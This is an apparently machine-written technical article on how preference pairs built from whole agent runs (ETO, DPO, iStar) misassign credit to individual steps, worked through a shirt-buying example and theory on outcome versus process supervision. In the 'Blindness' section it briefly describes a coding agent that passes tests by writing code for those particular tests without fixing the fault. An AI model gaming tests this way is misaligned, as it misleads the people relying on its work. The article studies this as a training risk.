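# Credit assignment flaws in preference pairs that label whole agent runs by success or failure

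## How preference pairs are made from complete agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It writes a command, an outside system (such as a website, a code interpreter or a simulated house) returns text, and the model writes its next command based on that text. Developers often improve agents using pairs of complete attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Training makes the model more likely to write the commands in the successful attempt and less likely to write those in the failed one.

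The method takes little labelling work because it needs only one verdict per attempt, but that verdict covers every step at once. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and long agent tasks make it worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts agent attempts at 10 to more than 100 turns. One coding set-up in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

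Labeling a whole run by its outcome can misjudge a single step in two ways. First, a good step may be part of a run that failed because something else went wrong. This kind of error is noise. It averages out over enough runs, and labeling smaller pieces of each run reduces it further. Second, if a careless action and a careful one always lead to the same outcome, outcome labels can't distinguish them, however many a developer collects. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the final outcome.

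### Runs and outcome labels

A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the environment's replies on one task. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write it as

$$e = (u, a_1, o_1, \dots, o_{n-1}, a_n)$$

where $u$ is the task instruction, $a_j$ the agent's action at step $j$, and $o_j$ the environment's reply. Their agents write a short passage of reasoning before each action. That passage counts as part of the action, so training changes the reasoning too.

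An *outcome label* is the verdict on a finished run, usually success or failure, with no information about the steps. In programming tasks, unit tests supply it. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the only question is whether the final code change passes the tests, as *AgentLens* (2026) describes. For research questions, a program or a second language model compares the final answer with a stored one. Simulated environments compute a score themselves. Four benchmarks recur in the experiments:

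- *ALFWorld*, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020): six types of household task in a text simulation, such as heating an object and putting it in a given place.
- *WebShop*, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022): a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent must buy an item that fits a written request.
- *ScienceWorld*, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022): 30 elementary-school science tasks in a text simulation, with a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the agent meets subgoals.
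- *GAIA*, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023): 466 questions that call for browsing, files and tools, each with one short answer that a program checks by near-exact match.

WebShop's score shows how much an outcome label can contain and still leave the steps out. Yao and colleagues compute it from the purchased item alone:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

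Here $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score if the item is the wrong type of product, and the price term is 1 or 0. A run succeeds fully when $r = 1$. The formula has no term for how the agent found the item.

### Four ways to buy a shirt

Suppose an agent must buy a blue cotton shirt for under 30 dollars, in a shop where every listing has a preselected colour. It makes four runs.

| Run | What the agent does | What it buys | Label |
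|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches, opens a listing, checks fabric and price, selects blue, buys | Blue cotton shirt, 24 dollars | Success |
| B | Searches, puts a polyester shirt in the cart, notices, removes it, opens the cotton listing, selects blue, buys | Blue cotton shirt, 24 dollars | Success |
| C | Searches, opens the first result, buys at once without reading | Blue cotton shirt, 22 dollars, by luck | Success |
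| D | Searches, opens the same listing as in run A, checks fabric and price, leaves the colour on grey, buys | Grey cotton shirt, 24 dollars | Failure |

Runs A, B and C score 1 and run D scores 2/3 under WebShop's formula, if we treat cotton as the attribute and blue as the option.

The shop is invented because WebShop has no cart. Clicking "Buy" there ends the episode, so run B could not happen in that form. Runs C and D have real counterparts. Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It fully succeeded 9.6% of the time. Song and colleagues print a run in which the agent was asked for a hair treatment in the colour "3pc". It found a suitable product within budget but never clicked the colour option, and scored 0.5.

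A *whole-run pair* consists of two complete runs of the same task, with the more successful one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Run D can be the rejected run in a pair with A, B or C. A and C cannot be paired because they tie, so nothing in the data marks the careful purchase as better than the blind one.

### The ETO recipe

Song and colleagues' method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), starts with imitation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, to reproduce *expert runs*, which are successful runs from a person or a stronger system. The WebShop runs came partly from people and partly from GPT-4. For ScienceWorld, a search algorithm produced the actions and GPT-4 wrote the accompanying reasoning. Expert runs averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld, which is short by 2026 standards.

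An "expert" run could be only partly successful. Song and colleagues kept GPT-4's WebShop runs if they scored above 0.7, so a run that met three of four requirements would qualify.

In the exploration phase that comes next, the imitation-trained agent attempts every training task once, and the environment returns a score for each attempt. The expert runs cover the same tasks, so each attempt can be compared with an expert run.

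For each task, the run with the higher score becomes the chosen one, $e_w$, and the run with the lower score becomes the rejected one, $e_l$. If the scores are equal, or if both runs succeed, Song and colleagues drop the pair. In the shirt example, suppose run A comes from the expert. If the agent produces run D, A is chosen and D is rejected. If it produces B or C, there is no pair, so the preference data does not record the detour or the lucky guess.

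The fourth step trains the agent on the pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the chosen item relative to the rejected one. The trained agent then explores again, and its new failures are used to make pairs for another round of training. Song and colleagues used two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld, because performance fell with further rounds. On WebShop, the average score rose from 63.1 after imitation to 67.4.

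### The DPO loss for runs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised the loss for single replies to a prompt. They began with a common goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback: a high expected reward $r$, from a model that stays close to a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model*. The ideal solution has a known form. For runs it reads

$$\pi_r(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right)$$

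where $\pi(e \mid u)$ is the probability that a model produces run $e$ on task $u$. The ideal agent thus starts from the reference model's probability for each run and scales it up with the reward. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference: a large $\beta$ keeps the agent close. $Z(u)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

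The remaining ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons. It puts the probability that $e_w$ beats $e_l$ at $\sigma(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$ turns any number into a probability. Both runs answer the same task, so $Z(u)$ cancels in the subtraction. Putting the agent in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one gives the loss that Song and colleagues minimize:

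$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,e_w,e_l)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)} \right)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over all pairs in the data. In ETO, the reference model is the agent at the start of the round. ETO sets $\beta$ to 0.1 for WebShop and ScienceWorld and 0.5 for ALFWorld.

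At the start of a round, the agent and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of run A by 4 and lowers that of run D by 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

A run contains text that the agent did not write, and this text must stay out of the calculation. Song and colleagues join the instruction, actions and replies into one sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_l$ and add up log-probabilities for the agent's tokens only:

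$$\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \sum_{k} \mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)\, \log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(t_k \in A)$ is 1 when token $t_k$ belongs to an action and 0 otherwise. The shop's search results therefore remain as context for the next action, but the agent is not trained to predict them. Leaving them out is also mathematically justified because the probability that the shop returns a given page after a given click does not depend on the agent's weights, so it would cancel in the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

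When the formula for the ideal agent is extended from single replies to whole runs, it assumes that the agent can set the probability of each run, although the agent controls only its own actions. This makes no difference in WebShop, where the same click always leads to the same page. On the live web, the same search can return different results on different days, so the loss is an approximation.

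### Where the two runs come from

ETO pairs an expert's run with one of the agent's, so the two runs differ in who wrote them as well as in outcome. GPT-4 has its own phrasing and habits of checking, and the agent may pick up parts of this style that did not contribute to the success.

Other datasets pair two of the agent's own runs. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes sampling several runs per task from an imitation-trained research agent, scoring them, and pairing the best two with the worst two. Dropping pairs with tied scores left about 21,000. Because both runs come from the same model, the difference in style disappears, but the chosen run can contain the agent's own accidents. Run C could hardly be chosen in ETO, where the agent's run is preferred only if it outscores the expert's, but C over D is an ordinary pair when both runs come from the agent.

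Making pairs from an agent's own runs also requires an agent that is already fairly good. Song and colleagues tried it on WebShop with a model that had not been trained to imitate experts, and its average score dropped from 17.9 to 12.5. When they first trained the model to imitate its own successful runs, its score rose to 48.4, and training on the same kind of pairs then raised it to 51.2.

Preference pairs can also mix guided and unguided runs from the same agent. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), a coding agent gets guidance and a second attempt at every problem where its first attempt failed the unit tests or produced no code change. Each correct run, guided or not, then forms a pair with an incorrect unguided run on the same problem.

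Some direct evidence suggests that the source matters, though it comes from *step-level pairs*, which compare two alternative actions at the same point in a run. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the selected steps fixed and varied only who supplied the good and bad actions. Pairing expert successes with the agent's failures led to 49.5% correct on 103 text-only GAIA questions, compared with 46.6% for expert successes and expert failures, and 42.7% for the agent's own successes and failures. The largest gap is about seven questions, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. But the gap is large enough that comparing two training methods tells us little if their pairs came from different sources.

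### Why builders use whole-run pairs

Developers label whole runs mainly because the labels take little extra work. A developer who can test an agent already has the unit tests, stored answers or scoring program needed to label its runs, and nobody has to judge individual steps. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) recommends the whole-run loss for tasks in which rewards for single steps are hard to define, but acknowledges that the supervision is coarse.

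Training can also happen offline, on a fixed collection of runs. Online reinforcement learning needs fresh runs throughout training, and each may involve dozens of web searches or program executions. *OffSeeker* gives this as its reason for choosing DPO. Offline training doesn't necessarily produce worse results. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which extracts local decisions from expert runs rather than pairing whole runs, reports 41.4% success on a retail customer-service benchmark, compared with 40.0% for an online method with the same base model.

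The saving is smaller when someone has to produce new expert runs. Li and colleagues estimate that a round of ETO on their task pool used about 212 million tokens, compared with about 141 million for having a language model score every step. Both figures exclude the tokens used to sample the agent's own runs, which both methods need. The ETO figure includes producing new expert runs, whereas Song and colleagues reused the ones they had already collected for imitation.

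Much larger systems than ETO still use whole-run pairs. MiroThinker is a family of open research agents that search the web, read pages and run code, sometimes over hundreds of turns. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes a preference stage between imitation and online reinforcement learning. The developers collect complete runs from the imitation-trained model, prefer those with a correct final answer, and train with the DPO loss plus an imitation loss on the chosen runs. The next version, described in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026), kept this stage and ranked runs only by answer correctness. The team set no rules about the number of steps or the form of the plan because it had observed that such rules introduce systematic biases and generalize poorly across tasks.

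It filters the runs before pairing them. A chosen run must show coherent reasoning and an explicit plan as well as a correct answer, while a rejected run must still reach a valid final answer. It also removes repetitive, truncated or malformed runs from both sides. This kind of filter would probably remove run C, which has no explicit plan, but run B would pass despite the wrong shirt.

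## How the loss spreads one verdict over every step

The DPO loss depends on two log-ratios, one for each run in the pair. An agent produces a run one action at a time, so each log-ratio is a sum with one term per action.

### One coefficient for the whole pair

Let $h_j$ stand for everything in the agent's context before step $j$: the instruction, its earlier actions and the environment's replies. The run's log-ratio is then

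$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

Call $M$ the *margin*, which is $\beta$ times the chosen run's sum minus $\beta$ times the rejected run's sum. The loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(M)$, and a training step moves the weights in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_j \mid h^w_j) \;-\; \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_j \mid h^l_j)\right]$$

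Each gradient in the brackets is the change in the weights that makes one action more likely. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-M)$, is always positive and does not depend on $j$. Training therefore pushes the probability of every chosen step up and every rejected step down with the same coefficient, whatever each step contributed. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* derives the same form, with one positive coefficient per pair. The sums are not divided by the number of steps, so a longer run contributes more terms.

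At the start of training, the margin is zero and the coefficient is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with ETO's setting for WebShop. The coefficient shrinks as the margin grows, to about 0.027 at the margin of 1 in the earlier example. It shrinks for the whole pair at once, even if the margin came from a few phrases and the agent still makes the mistake that made the rejected run fail.

### Runs A and D, step by step

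In runs A and D of the shirt example, the agent searches, opens the cotton listing and checks the fabric and price. In run A it then selects blue and buys, while in run D it buys with the colour still set to grey.

If these three steps match word for word, including the reasoning, their gradients appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancel exactly. This holds throughout training because both runs in a pair always share one coefficient. The pair's gradient therefore comes entirely from the three remaining steps.

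The example below uses a toy model with a separate adjustable score for each action in each context. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The starting probabilities are invented, and the example shows the first update, with a step size of 10.

| Step | Context | Coefficient | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A selects blue | Listing open, colour on grey | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
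| Run D buys | Listing open, colour on grey | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Run A buys | Listing open, colour on blue | +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The same coefficient changes these probabilities by very different amounts, because an action that is already nearly certain can't become much more likely. All three changes are in the right direction. Because the two runs share an opening, this whole-run pair works almost like a step-level pair made at the point where the agent went wrong.

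Now suppose run D had opened with a differently worded search. Every later step in D then has a different context from its counterpart in A, so nothing cancels exactly. D's check of the fabric and price was as sensible as A's, but it gets a coefficient of −0.05. If the agent made that check with probability 0.70, the update lowers the probability to 0.63. The harm affects every step from the point where the runs diverge.

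This effect is weaker in a real language model, which uses the same weights in every context. The upward push on A's check and the downward push on D's act on much the same weights, so they partly cancel. Exact cancellation probably doesn't last long in practice, because an agent that writes out its reasoning before each action seldom produces the same passage twice.

A chosen run can also become less likely even though the loss pushes its probability up. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain in *From r to Q* why this often happens. Averaged over text sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference model and the agent. That divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio falls below zero once the agent differs from the reference model. If developers first train the reference model to imitate the chosen texts,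 those texts resemble its own samples, and their average log-ratio falls too. ETO comes close to this case because the expert runs that the agent first imitates are later used as the chosen runs. In a summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues found that after such imitation, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected texts declined while the gap between them widened.

### What the pushes add up to on average

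A single pair can lower the probability of a good step. Whether training as a whole lowers it depends on how often that step appears in chosen and in rejected runs.

Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on a task. Draw two runs independently from the current agent, which at this point equals the reference model, and keep the pair if one run succeeded and the other failed. The chosen run is then a random success. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the probabilities of all successful runs add up to $p$, its average gradient is

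$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_w)\right] = \sum_{e \text{ succeeds}} \frac{\pi_\theta(e)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(e) = \frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

The same argument for the rejected run, a random failure, gives $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. With the starting coefficient of $\beta/2$, the expected first update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\beta}{2p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

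On average, then, the first update changes the weights in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. This is an ordinary *policy gradient*, the basic update of reinforcement learning, and a standard result breaks it down by step:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \big(Q(h_j,a_j) - V(h_j)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)\right]$$

$Q(h_j,a_j)$ is the step value, the probability of success if the current agent continues after action $a_j$. $V(h_j)$ is the average step value over the actions the agent might have taken at that point. The difference is called the *advantage*. The expected push on a step is thus proportional to how much better the step was than the agent's average choice, even though only whole runs are labeled.

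Suppose the agent checks the fabric in half of its runs, and succeeds in 60% of the runs with a check and 40% of those without one. In 100 pairs, about 60 chosen runs and 40 rejected runs will contain the check. Training then pushes the check's probability up about 60 times and down about 40 times, a net of about 20 upward pushes. The downward pushes are noise, and the correct upward pushes outweigh them.

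The number of pairs needed depends on how much the step matters. With success rates of 60% and 40%, about 48 pairs are enough for the net push to be twice its random error. With 51% and 49%, it takes about 5,000. A long run probably contains many steps with effects that small.

### The same noise in online reinforcement learning

Online methods that reward only the outcome have this problem too. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several of them raise some function of $p$ on each task. The table adds whole-run DPO's first update. Its factor $1/(p(1-p))$, derived above, is the derivative of the log-odds of success.

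| Method | What it raises on each task | Weight of a task with $p = 0.1$, relative to one with $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient, with reward 1 or 0 | $p$ | 1 |
| GRPO, which scores each run against others on the same task | about $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.7 |
| Whole-run DPO, one mixed pair per task | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.8 |
| Imitating the agent's own successful samples | about $\log p$ | 5 |

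These methods weight hard tasks differently, but within a task they all follow $\nabla p$, so on average they credit steps in the same way. If a developer draws only one pair of runs per task and discards ties, DPO and REINFORCE also weight tasks the same way. A mixed pair occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cancels the fraction in DPO's gradient and leaves $\beta \nabla p$.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* starts from GRPO and reaches a similar equivalence. It writes GRPO's update as an average of chosen-minus-rejected differences, with a weight of $\sqrt{mn}/K$ for a group of $K$ runs that contains $m$ successes and $n$ failures. It concludes that DPO and GRPO share an optimization direction. That is true of each pair, but when DPO's coefficients differ from pair to pair, their weighted sum can point in a different direction from GRPO's update.

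### Where the averaging fails

The derivation assumes many pairs, an agent that still equals the reference model, and chosen runs from that same agent. Actual training departs from all three.

ETO collects one run per task in each round, so a task contributes at most one pair. If the failed run contains a good step, the loss treats that step as bad, and there is no second pair on the same task to correct the error. Only similar steps in other tasks can correct it, so the error may never be corrected for a step specific to one task.

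The result also holds only for the first update. After that, the margins and coefficients differ, while the runs still come from the earlier agent. Because training fits a fixed set of pairs, anything that separates the chosen from the rejected runs in that set will lower the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio difference of 50 brings a pair's loss below 0.01. The agent can reach that difference by making one peculiar sentence in the rejected run extremely unlikely, without learning anything about shirts. Sampling new runs each round, as ETO does, limits this effect.

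Expert runs cause a different problem. Suppose the chosen run is a fixed expert run $e_E$ and the rejected run is a random failure by the agent. The expected first update on that task becomes

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_E) + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right]$$

The failed runs still contribute a policy gradient, while the expert run contributes plain imitation, which raises the probability of every expert step, including stock phrases and unnecessary clicks. When both runs come from the agent, a harmless habit is as common in the rejected runs as in the chosen ones, so its effects cancel on average. But an expert's habit may never appear in a rejected run, in which case more pairs of the same kind only reinforce it.

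The extra push starts small because ETO's agent has already imitated these expert runs, and imitation training brings the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(e_E)$ over all tasks towards zero. But the preference pairs come only from tasks where the agent fell short of the expert, and the average over those tasks need not be zero.

### Blindness

Even with unlimited pairs from the right agent, training optimizes the success rate. For single answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines one indicator for correct reasoning and another for a correct answer, and sets the reward equal to the second alone.

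The same distinction works for runs. Let $x$ be the share of the agent's runs that follow a sound process, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the success rates with and without one. Then

$$p = x\,s_1 + (1-x)\,s_0, \qquad \frac{dp}{dx} = s_1 - s_0$$

The loss encourages a sound process only to the extent that it succeeds more often. Run C bought the first result unread, which seldom works, as Yao and colleagues found with a fixed rule on WebShop. Here $s_1$ is well above $s_0$, so more pairs will correct the error of rewarding C.

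In run B, by contrast, putting a shirt in the cart and taking it out again never changes what the agent buys, so $s_1$ equals $s_0$ and the average push on this detour is zero, however many pairs there are. In a small dataset, the detour becomes more or less common by chance.

The difference can also be negative. If a coding agent passes the tests more often by writing code for those particular tests than by fixing the fault, $s_0$ exceeds $s_1$. Training then moves the agent away from sound work, and more data makes that shift more reliable.

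Credit assignment can also fail when the recorded text leaves out something that affected the result. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from the history, the action and the outcome even whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden coin toss determines the action, with heads leading to action 1 and tails to action 0, and the run always succeeds. Action 1 might work on either toss while action 0 works only on tails, or action 0 might work on either toss while action 1 works only on heads. Both cases produce identical records.

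This problem mostly doesn't affect an agent's own runs, because the agent chooses its actions from the text in its context and some randomness, so its choices can't depend on a hidden fact. An expert's choices can depend on facts missing from the record, as when a person buys the right shirt after looking at a photograph that the text omits. The choice then looks like a lucky guess or a rule that the agent should copy.

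### Does step credit emerge in practice?

Rafailov and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case that the DPO loss can assign credit by itself. They treat each token as an action and show that, for the ideal agent $\pi^*$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)} = r(h_j,a_j) + V^*(h_{j+1}) - V^*(h_j)$$

$V^*$ measures how good the prospects are from a given point. When the reward comes only at the end, $r$ is zero before the last step, so an action's log-ratio is the change it made to those prospects. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward of 1 for success, the ideal agent very nearly multiplies each action's probability by its step value under the reference model and divides by the average step value at that point.

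Assume that in run D the agent succeeds 95% of the time after selecting blue, never after buying in grey, and 15% of the time after anything else. With the starting probabilities from the table of pushes, the average step value is 0.30. The ideal agent would select blue with probability 0.95 and almost never buy in grey. The three good opening steps would keep probabilities close to the appropriate values, even though run D failed.

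Their theorem shows that DPO can represent any reward on single tokens, up to differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged. It assumes that both texts start from the same prompt and run to the end, so that the starting value cancels as $Z(u)$ did. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which outcome labels violate. Under the formula, a failed run should sometimes be preferred to a successful one, but in whole-run pairs it never is. No finite reward difference fits such labels exactly, so further training can always widen the margin.

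A model that can represent the right credit also may not learn it. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the training data. They tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In their main example, a poster who had given a salary expectation of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values.

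This finding comes from visual inspection of selected examples with planted errors. Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative and did not measure how often the model locates an error. A false figure in a short summary is also much easier to locate than a bad decision early in a 60-turn run.

Their search experiment is a more practical check. Under the theory, searching for the text to which the trained model assigns the highest probability amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidate continuations at each point instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as the judge on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The token scores evidently contain useful information, but they are not accurate enough to guide a wider search.

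### iStar

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, tried the idea on agents. Their method, iStar, trains a second model on whole-run pairs with the DPO loss and uses it to score steps for the agent. The score of an action is

$$r_\phi(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

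where $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ the agent's most recent snapshot. At each training step, the agent attempts a task several times, and the outcomes sort its runs into pairs for the scoring model. iStar standardizes both the outcome rewards and the step scores across the group, adds them with an adjustable weight, and updates the agent by online reinforcement learning.

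Liu and colleagues compared it with RLOO, an online method that uses only outcomes, starting from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and some mistakes are irreversible. The main comparison averages results over three random seeds, while the ablation, which swaps out parts of the method, uses one.

| Training signal | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
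|---|---|---|
| *Three seeds* | | |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |
| *One seed* | | |
| RLOO, outcomes only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards supplied by the puzzle | – | 87.5 |
| iStar scores added to the outcome before standardizing | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| iStar scores for single tokens | 82.0 | 89.1 |
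| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

iStar's gain over training on outcomes alone is large on both tasks, and it matched RLOO's final WebShop score in about half as many training steps. Its lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between seeds. Liu and colleagues report each method's best validation score, which inflates all the results. They describe gains of 14% and 48% in the hard scenarios of SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social conversations, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or by about 2% and 7%.

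iStar is good evidence that whole-run preferences contain usable information about steps. It is weaker evidence for the ETO recipe, in which the agent learns from the pairs directly. iStar's pairs are always fresh, both runs come from the current agent, and the reference model keeps up with it. These conditions are close to those under which the average update is a policy gradient. The agent also continues to receive the outcome reward itself.

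The experiments measure whether the agent succeeds more often, not whether the scores identify the right steps. Outperforming the puzzle's own step rewards doesn't show that they do, because those rewards are simple penalties that don't measure how much each move helped. Zhang calls such ratios proxies for credit until someone checks them against what happens when the agent takes a different action.

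### The theory of outcome and process supervision

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much more data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each run (outcome supervision) instead of the reward at every step (process supervision). They show that the difference is at most polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than the labels.

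Their basic method looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. For a dataset $D$ of runs with $H$ steps each, the error in the estimated performance of an agent $\pi$ is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions considered, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state with how often the agent that collected the data did, and is the largest such ratio over all state-action pairs.

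A reward estimate that is too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total, but Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't always cancel when many runs pass through the same state. Suppose agents reach one shirt listing by several routes and leave it by several others. If the estimates were wrong by different amounts on different routes in, no single error on the way out could offset them all, and some totals would be wrong.

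The argument requires that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. It also assumes that the data cover the actions a better agent would take, and that the true reward is among the candidates. The requirement about states is difficult for language models, because when the state is the entire text so far, two runs that differ by one word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues note that in this common use of DPO, coverage of single actions reduces to coverage of whole runs.

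The coverage factor can be much larger for whole runs than for single actions. Suppose each step offers two actions, a good agent always takes the right one, and the data come from choosing at random. The coverage factor is then 2 for single actions and $2^H$ for runs of $H$ steps, which is about 1,000 at 10 steps and more than $10^{19}$ at 64. A real agent falls between these extremes, depending on how similarly it treats two histories that lead to the same page.

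Even when the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with run length, the increase can be large. With equal coverage, the same guarantee requires about 2,100 times as many runs at 64 steps as at 5, although this is an upper bound and fewer may be enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates the cause with a simple construction. At each of $H$ steps, one of two actions earns slightly more, by an amount $\Delta$, and the learner receives only a random final result of 0 or $H$ whose average equals the total reward. Detecting the better action at one step takes on the order of $H^2/\Delta^2$ runs. If each step had its own random 0-or-1 result, on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ runs would be enough, so at 64 steps learning from the final result alone takes about 4,000 times as many runs.

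Jia and colleagues extend the result to preference pairs and to DPO, assuming that the environment is deterministic and that the ideal agent is among those that training can reach. The bound then gains a factor of $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the range of total rewards. For a success to beat a failure 99% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, the range must be at least 4.6, so the factor is at least about 9,800.

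These guarantees also apply only to data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that must find good runs by exploring, and identifies a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and step feedback in that setting.

Developers who can run rollouts may want to turn outcomes into step rewards. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whichever agent supplies the rollouts. Rewarding each step by its raw step value can change which behaviour is best, because adding up success probabilities counts the same chance of success repeatedly. They construct a task in which the agent that maximizes this sum earns less than the best agent by at least a third of the maximum reward.

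All of this theory is about noise. In Jia and colleagues' model, process supervision reveals how the same total reward is divided among the steps. A careless action that never changes the total has a step reward no lower than a careful one's, so revealing the step rewards would not expose it. A person who reads the run and marks the action as careless adds information that the total does not contain. The theorem does not compare outcome labels with such labels.

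## Good steps punished because the run failed

In run D, the agent searched sensibly, opened the right listing and checked the fabric and price, but then bought the shirt in grey instead of blue. Whole-run DPO pushes down the probability of all four steps with the same coefficient, even though the first three were sound. The exception is when the chosen run contains the same three steps word for word, because the upward and downward pushes on them then cancel.

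In long failed runs, a larger share of the punished steps are good. If a coding agent works soundly for 59 turns and breaks the program on turn 60, the loss pushes down the 59 good turns along with the bad one. It pushes down far fewer good turns when the agent goes wrong on its first turn. Song and colleagues list this among the limitations of ETO, which treats a failed agent as if it had acted wrongly from the beginning, even though it may have gone wrong partway through.

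Failed runs often seem to be nearly right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failed run as "usually mostly correct, with one bad step". Verma also reports that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but this figure comes second-hand from another project and deserves little weight. *STEP* (2025) gives examples from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer and a phone. In these examples, the successful and failed runs share similar reasoning until one critical decision. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such failures are.

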